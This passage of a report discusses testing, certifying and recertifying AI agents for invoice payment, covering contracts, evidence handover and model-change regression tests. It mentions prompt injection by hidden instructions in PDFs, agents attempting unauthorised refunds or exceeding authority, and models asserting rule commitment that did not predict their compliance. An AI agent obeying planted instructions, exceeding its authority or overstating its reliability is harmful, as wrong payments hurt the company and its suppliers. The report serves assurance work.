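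How much each of the starter kit's risks matters depends heavily on the job. Offensive language could ruin a public chatbot but hardly matters for an agent that sends a few emails a day to suppliers' accounts departments. Invented information is a nuisance when it concerns opening hours, but an invented delivery record leads to a payment for goods that never came.

The same output can be right for one user and a failure for another, like the hotel revenue figures in Knovel's test of City Developments' agent. Testers cannot grade such an answer with a general library of attacks, because the grade depends on who works in which department.

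The invoice company could share the work with an outside tester, who would know how to hide an instruction in a PDF, simulate a slow payment system and check whether repeated runs give the same result. The clerks would still have to say which invoices the agent should pay.

AIUC's filing outlines what the resulting file might contain for a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The vendor shows how it restricts and logs the agent's tools. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The file records the pass criteria, the faults found, the repairs and retests, the remaining risk and any conditions of approval. AIUC calls this kind of review "deployment-specific assurance" and says people inside the institution may do it if they are competent and independent of those who built and run the agent. Otherwise the institution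 should bring in outsiders.

Singapore's sandbox produces no certificate. The results stay between the tester and the company that built or deployed the application, unless they agree to share them with IMDA. Participants do publish limited details, including the test design, the thresholds that separated good results from bad, the effort required, and what went wrong. Another company can learn from these how to test a similar agent, but not whether the first one passed. Keeping results private probably makes firms more willing to take part, but it also prevents buyers from comparing products.

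The testers have commercial interests too. IMDA warns that a firm that worked for free in the pilot may use the sandbox to win paying customers. But the conflict is less serious when the deployer pays for testing than when a vendor pays for certification. The vendor wants a certificate to show buyers, while the invoice company would hire a tester to avoid paying the wrong supplier, so a lenient tester would cost it money.

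### Certifying one task at a time

Certificates could also become narrower. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that certification should be task-specific, so that certifying an agent to compare products doesn't also permit it to pay for them. Their paper starts from a different question, whether an online platform may shut out an agent that a customer has authorised to use the customer's account. A supplier's web portal might block the invoice agent this way, even though a clerk may log in and download the same bills by hand.

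Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and agent makers invest too little, because the platform can shut them out after they have spent the money. If users can send any agent they like, its maker has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Under the third arrangement, which Zhang and Xu prefer, the platform must admit an agent that meets checkable requirements, such as explicit authorisation, an audit trail and the user's ability to revoke access, but may refuse one that doesn't. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but use illustrative values and don't estimate effects on any real platform.

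In that scheme, a certificate gives an agent access to systems, so the certificate's scope matters much more than if it only reassured a buyer. If a certificate for reading invoices also gave access to the payment screen, the agent would gain an ability that nobody had tested.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that no agent can keep its failure rate below one fixed limit for every possible goal, however many steps the goal takes. Errors accumulate over long tasks. If they are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes ten steps without an error 99% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The paper proposes certifying the parts of an environment that an agent has demonstrably mastered, and proves that one can't infer an accurate picture of the rest from the agent's behaviour. An accounts department is much messier than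 a mathematical environment, but the result is a good reason to distrust any single failure rate for a general agent.

Certifying an agent separately for each task would be expensive. If customers used one agent for 20 kinds of work and the vendor changed the model every quarter, recertifying every task after each change would take 80 rounds of testing a year. Vendors would probably certify only the tasks that many customers share.

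An outside certificate might be useful for invoices, because comparing an invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record is much the same job in thousands of companies. An outside body could write a standard test for it, with agreed documents, a fixed set of tools and a published pass mark. If the invoice company's version of the agent matched the certified one, the certificate could spare the company some of the work of testing the agent on its 392 routine invoices a day. The company would still need its own clerks to judge the other eight.

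## Handing over test evidence and testing again after changes

A test result from an outside tester, model developer or vendor applies to the invoice company's agent only if the company runs the agent under the same conditions as the test. Somebody has to compare the test conditions with the company's own, and compare them again whenever either changes.

### Results that hold under stated conditions

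In assume-guarantee reasoning, a supplier states its result in the form "if conditions A hold, the component does G", and whoever uses the component must show that those conditions hold in their own setting. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit.

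Formally, a component M satisfies its contract if

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

M meets its contract if everything it might do either fulfils the guarantee or happens when the assumptions are false. A component can therefore meet its contract and still do a lot of damage. If the other service reports a limit of €5,000 instead of €50, an agent that refunds €4,000 has met its contract.

Test results for agents are rates, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, multiply the probabilities along the chain. Suppose a vendor shows that its agent pays the right account 99.9% of the time when the supplier's record is correct, and the company finds that the record is correct for 99% of its invoices. Then

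P(record and payment both correct) = 0.99 × 0.999 = 98.9%

At 400 invoices a day, about four arrive under conditions that the vendor's result doesn't cover. This company would gain more from cleaning up its records than from buying a better agent.

### How carmakers reuse tested parts

The car industry has a procedure for parts whose maker doesn't know which vehicle they will end up in. Its safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier designs and validates the part using justified assumptions about the vehicle, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). The buyer then has to confirm those assumptions. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

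In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues worked through the real case of a software component that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a set position. They developed the component without a particular machine in mind, then reused it in two. Their method treats a test result as a guarantee that depends on assumptions taken from the test conditions. If an assumption doesn't hold on a particular machine, the integrator can redesign the system around the component, modify the component or replace it.

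A contract may also leave out an assumption. In one of their examples, one component's timing depends on how engineers configured the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine. A related component's contract leaves out the compiler, so somebody has to re-examine that contract. Similarly, an invoice vendor could report an accuracy figure without mentioning that a clerk had straightened every scan.

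The comparison with cars is imperfect. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component does, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that machine-learning components violate this assumption. The industry now has a separate document for AI models, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the conventional parts. A safety element is also only part of a vehicle function, whereas an invoice agent does nearly the whole job.

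A more serious difference is that nobody can list all of a general agent's assumptions. A chip maker can state a temperature range, a voltage and a few dozen other conditions. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can enumerate an agent's possible failures at design time, so nobody can fully list the conditions that would prevent them. An agent can also break the conditions it depends on. If it records a payment wrongly on Monday, it can't rely on the ledger to reveal a duplicate on Tuesday.

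*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests checking the list from both sides, by asking whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about how the product will be used and whether the supplier has considered everything relevant about how its component will be built in. The invoice company could do a version of this in an afternoon, with the vendor's engineer and the senior clerk in the same room. The list would still have gaps, but probably far fewer.

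### The handover for the invoice agent

The vendor or developer would fill in the first two columns of this table, and the company the other two.

| Supplier's result | Assumptions of use | Company's check | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely obeys hidden instructions | Attacks arrive by the routes the developer tried | Send booby-trapped PDFs through a copy of the accounts mailbox | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
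| The agent copies 99.8% of totals correctly | Clear scans, in the languages and layouts tested | Compare a month's invoices with the vendor's list of layouts | Layouts that suppliers adopt later |
| The agent detects duplicate invoices | Each supplier has one number, and the payment history is complete | Search for suppliers with two numbers | Mergers that nobody has recorded yet |
| The harness blocks payments above €10,000 | Every payment passes through the harness, in euros | Attempt €10,001 with each of the agent's logins, and in another currency | Split payments, if the limit applies to each payment separately |
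| Fewer than 0.1% of payments are wrong | A clerk approved each payment | Compare with the company's own approval settings | The error rate without approval, which the company must measure itself |

The check in the third row would have caught the double payment to the merged supplier, because the company would have found the supplier's second number. The vendor's test may have been sound, but the company didn't meet one of the test's conditions.

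Somebody should also be responsible for each assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) asks which assumptions each party accepts, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if an assumption fails. It also warns that a payment recorded within budget doesn't prove that the service charged no additional fees. A clerk therefore has to compare the agent's records with the bank statement, which the agent didn't write.

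### Documents that could carry the evidence

Developers most often hand over test evidence in system cards, though few cards cover the agent itself. A card describes how the developer ran its tests, but it doesn't list conditions for a particular buyer to confirm.

A bill of materials lists a product's components and where they came from. OpenAI recommends one for each agent as part of establishing its identity. A buyer can use it to check whether the version they are running is the one in a test report, though it contains no test results itself. CoSAI's minimum evidence includes a software bill of materials for model developers but not for agent vendors, whose products probably change more often.

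In its list, CoSAI also asks model developers for bias evaluations and documents on training data. Platform providers should supply commitments on handling incidents and a summary of their penetration tests. For the most independent agents, CoSAI wants a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. The list would make a good checklist for a purchasing department, but it doesn't cover assumptions of use, and a buyer can't assume that a vendor follows it.

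Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act is the only one of these arrangements set out in law. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tools, services and components in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty isn't in force yet and won't cover the invoice agent. Suppliers also owe this help only to the provider, so a company that only deploys the system gets no rights from Article 25(4).

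Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose something closer to what the invoice company needs. Each party would write a "responsibility envelope", which sets out its obligations to the parties downstream and the boundaries for intervening. An agent would be ready for deployment only when five conditions hold:

- somebody has documented how all the components depend on one another
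- testing covers every combination of components that could be active together
- every party has written its envelope
- people have rehearsed the plans for responding to incidents
- users have taken part in validating the way the system obtains their consent

The second condition is unrealistic for an agent with more than a few tools. The proposal is also untried. Hu and colleagues tested a monitor that spots failing runs early, but they did not test an envelope. Even so, the invoice company could put a one-page envelope in its contract, with the vendor's assumptions of use on it.

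### What ends an approval

A signed approval covers one configuration under one set of conditions. Any of these changes can void it:

- **A new model version**, or a different model behind the same name.
- **A reworded instruction**, including one that the vendor adds to fix another customer's problem.
- **A new or updated tool or connector.** OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only connector the ability to write, and wants newly exposed actions blocked until their owner has reviewed them.
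- **New data**, as when a large supplier changes its billing software.
- **A new business rule**, such as a lower payment limit.

The vendor may not know about the last two, and the company may not know about the others.

Replacing an agent's model can change how the agent behaves, even if its instructions and memory stay the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this in 5,760 runs. They gave three models the same role description, rules and memories, then 96 multiple-choice dilemmas in which somebody challenged the agent's decision. Rerunning the same model changed its rate of compliance with the rules by less than one percentage point. Swapping GLM for Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 points and swapping DeepSeek for Gemma changed it by 2.5, though the second difference was barely statistically significant. Swapping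 GLM for DeepSeek made no measurable difference.

The invoice agent would make 66 more mistakes a year if its error rate on awkward invoices rose by 3.3 percentage points. The company couldn't detect such a rise by asking the agent, because in every run the model had first generated a statement of strong commitment to the rules.

The added role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had almost no effect on the other two models. Text that a vendor has tuned for one model may therefore do little for the next. These models came from different makers, and an upgrade within one family may well change less.

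A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite an Anthropic report on three faults in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. In their small trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a hidden change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could easily have been chance.

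### How much notice suppliers give

The vendor can avoid some surprises by pinning the agent to one named version of the model. This works until the developer retires that version, after which requests to it fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and most current models will remain available for at least a year after release. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later.

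Sixty days contain about 42 working days, so the 38-day shadow trial would just fit if the vendor adapted its harness in the first four working days. But Anthropic emails the customers who use the model directly, here the vendor, and the invoice company may hear weeks later. Different dates may apply if the vendor gets the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service.

OpenAI's notice periods can be longer. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an email to developers, announced shutdowns over the following three to six months. But pinning a model requires naming a dated version, because OpenAI's undated names can point to different versions over time. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks what will happen to the name "gpt-5-mini" after the dated version behind it shuts down on 11 December 2026. An agent that uses an undated name could get a new model without the vendor changing anything.

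A provider can withdraw the harness too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents. Pinning the model wouldn't have helped a vendor that had built its product with Agent Builder.

Some business platforms leave customers much less time. Microsoft upgrades the models in its Copilot Studio agents automatically and lets customers keep the retired model for another 30 days. When it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, customers had from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test their agents and could postpone the change once, by 30 days. These dates come from itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an IT firm's copy of Microsoft's notice. The invoice company receives 168 awkward invoices in a month of about 21 working days. Even if the new model handled all of them correctly, the company could show only that the model's failure rate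 was below 1.8%, which isn't enough to meet the 1% pass mark.

Microsoft's "declarative agents", a simpler kind of agent, moved to GPT-5.1 in January 2026, according to another notice copied by itelio. They moved to GPT-5.2 in March, according to itelio's *Copilot extensibility*. The March upgrade reached users at different times, so two colleagues using the same agent might briefly have had different models.

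### Rerunning old cases

A regression test reruns old cases to check that what used to work still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases drawn from core tasks and past failures. A company would rerun it after any change to the model, the instructions or the way the system finds documents, and after major changes to the documents. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set, which for the invoice company would be recent invoices, to check whether the agent can handle what suppliers are sending now.

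*RADE* also offers a simple measure of how much an update changed:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

For the invoice agent, the possible outcomes are pay, send back and refer. Suppose the old version got three of 300 awkward invoices wrong, and the new version also gets three wrong, but different ones. Both versions score 99%, while D is 6/300, or 2%. A clerk can look at those six invoices and find three improvements and three new mistakes, and one of the new mistakes may involve the company's largest supplier.

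D misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same, such as paying the right invoice to the wrong account, so the company still has to compare the payment records. D also includes ordinary variation between runs, so the company should run the old version twice, as Kang and colleagues did with their models, to find out how often the results differ.

Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk and blocking any update that misses one. In their trial of seven Claude models, the login and database code mostly stayed stable, while structured output changed more. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra data, which could make a payment connector reject it. They concede that they set their thresholds by intuition and have no good measure of whether 25 prompts cover enough. The invoice company already has pass marks from its acceptance test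 and should keep them, because it is tempting to relax them during an upgrade.

To catch unannounced changes, the company could run 50 cases in the sandbox every night, chosen because the agent has always handled them correctly. If a hidden change affected 6% of such cases, one night's run would have a 95% chance of revealing it. At €0.50 a case, this costs €25 a night. The vendor should also log the model version with every payment so the company can tell which payments to recheck.

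### Agreeing the change plan in advance

American regulators faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, because a manufacturer might have needed a new authorisation for each significant improvement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

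The invoice company and its vendor could agree on a similar plan in a few sentences. The vendor may move the agent to a newer version of the same model after 30 days' notice. The company reruns the acceptance test with the original pass marks and 50 new awkward invoices. If the new version fails, the vendor restores the old one. A device manufacturer usually controls its own software, but the vendor can't restore a model that the developer has retired. The plan therefore needs a fallback, such as returning the work to the clerks.

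Jenkins and colleagues list open research questions, including what evidence should justify recertification. For one workflow, a company can settle this by contract, preferably before an upgrade is due and time is short.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule of suspending an agent as soon as its model changes and reinstating it only after it passes validation again, with no exceptions for the top two tiers of agents. That seems excessive for invoices, because clerks can approve every payment while the tests run. But approving 400 payments a day properly takes ten hours of work, so the company needs enough staff for the weeks of testing.

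The table gives a rule for each kind of change.

| Change | What to test again | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | The frozen set, with several runs of each exceptional case | Continue with the old wording |
| New business rule | The frozen set with corrected answers, plus new cases on both sides of the rule | Refer every invoice that the rule affects |
| New invoice layout or supplier database | At least 59 of the affected invoices, with no failures | Refer the affected invoices |
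| Updated connector with the same functions | Each action in the sandbox, including a late confirmation, then the frozen set | Continue with the old connector, or pay only with a clerk's approval |
| New tool or new write action | The same, plus hostile cases and combinations with existing permissions | Continue without it; pay only with approval when it first goes live |
| New model version | The full acceptance test with fresh cases, then a shadow trial | Continue on the old version; pay only with approval when the new one first goes live |
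| Unexplained failure in the nightly run | The frozen set, while the vendor investigates | Pay only with a clerk's approval |

The second row is easy to get wrong. If the company lowers its approval limit from €10,000 to €5,000, some of the expected answers in the old test become wrong, so an agent that follows the new rule will fail those cases.

### Keeping up with new models

Rerunning old cases is cheap. The acceptance test's 2,995 routine and 299 awkward invoices cost about €1,650 to run again, at €0.50 each. New evidence takes more staff time because people have to supply the answers. Fifty new awkward invoices take two clerks a combined 25 hours, and a full shadow trial takes 152 hours of review over 38 working days.

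Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. A company that adopted all five and repeated the shadow trial each time would spend 190 of the year's 250 working days in trials. If a platform changed the model every two months, six trials would take 228 days.

The company can reduce retesting by skipping most releases. If the vendor can keep the same model version available for a year, the company needs only one full trial a year. It would miss some improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection, so a serious security weakness would justify an earlier upgrade.

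The company can also run a cheaper trial in which the old version keeps working while the new one runs in shadow mode beside it. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one is wrong too or the two disagree. So

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreements in which the new version is wrong

Reviewers then need to check only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 12 of 304 awkward invoices, the review takes six hours instead of 152. The result is weaker because the uncertainty in the two rates adds up. If the old version's failure rate is below 1% and the new version is right in all 12 disagreements, the company can conclude only that the new version's failure rate is below about 2%. That does not meet the pass mark, but it is enough to decide whether to give the new version a full trial.

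The company can make this comparison only while both versions are available, so it should ask about pinning and notice periods before it signs the contract. If the model changes every two months and the vendor can't pin it, the clerks may have to keep approving every payment indefinitely, and most of the expected savings would disappear.
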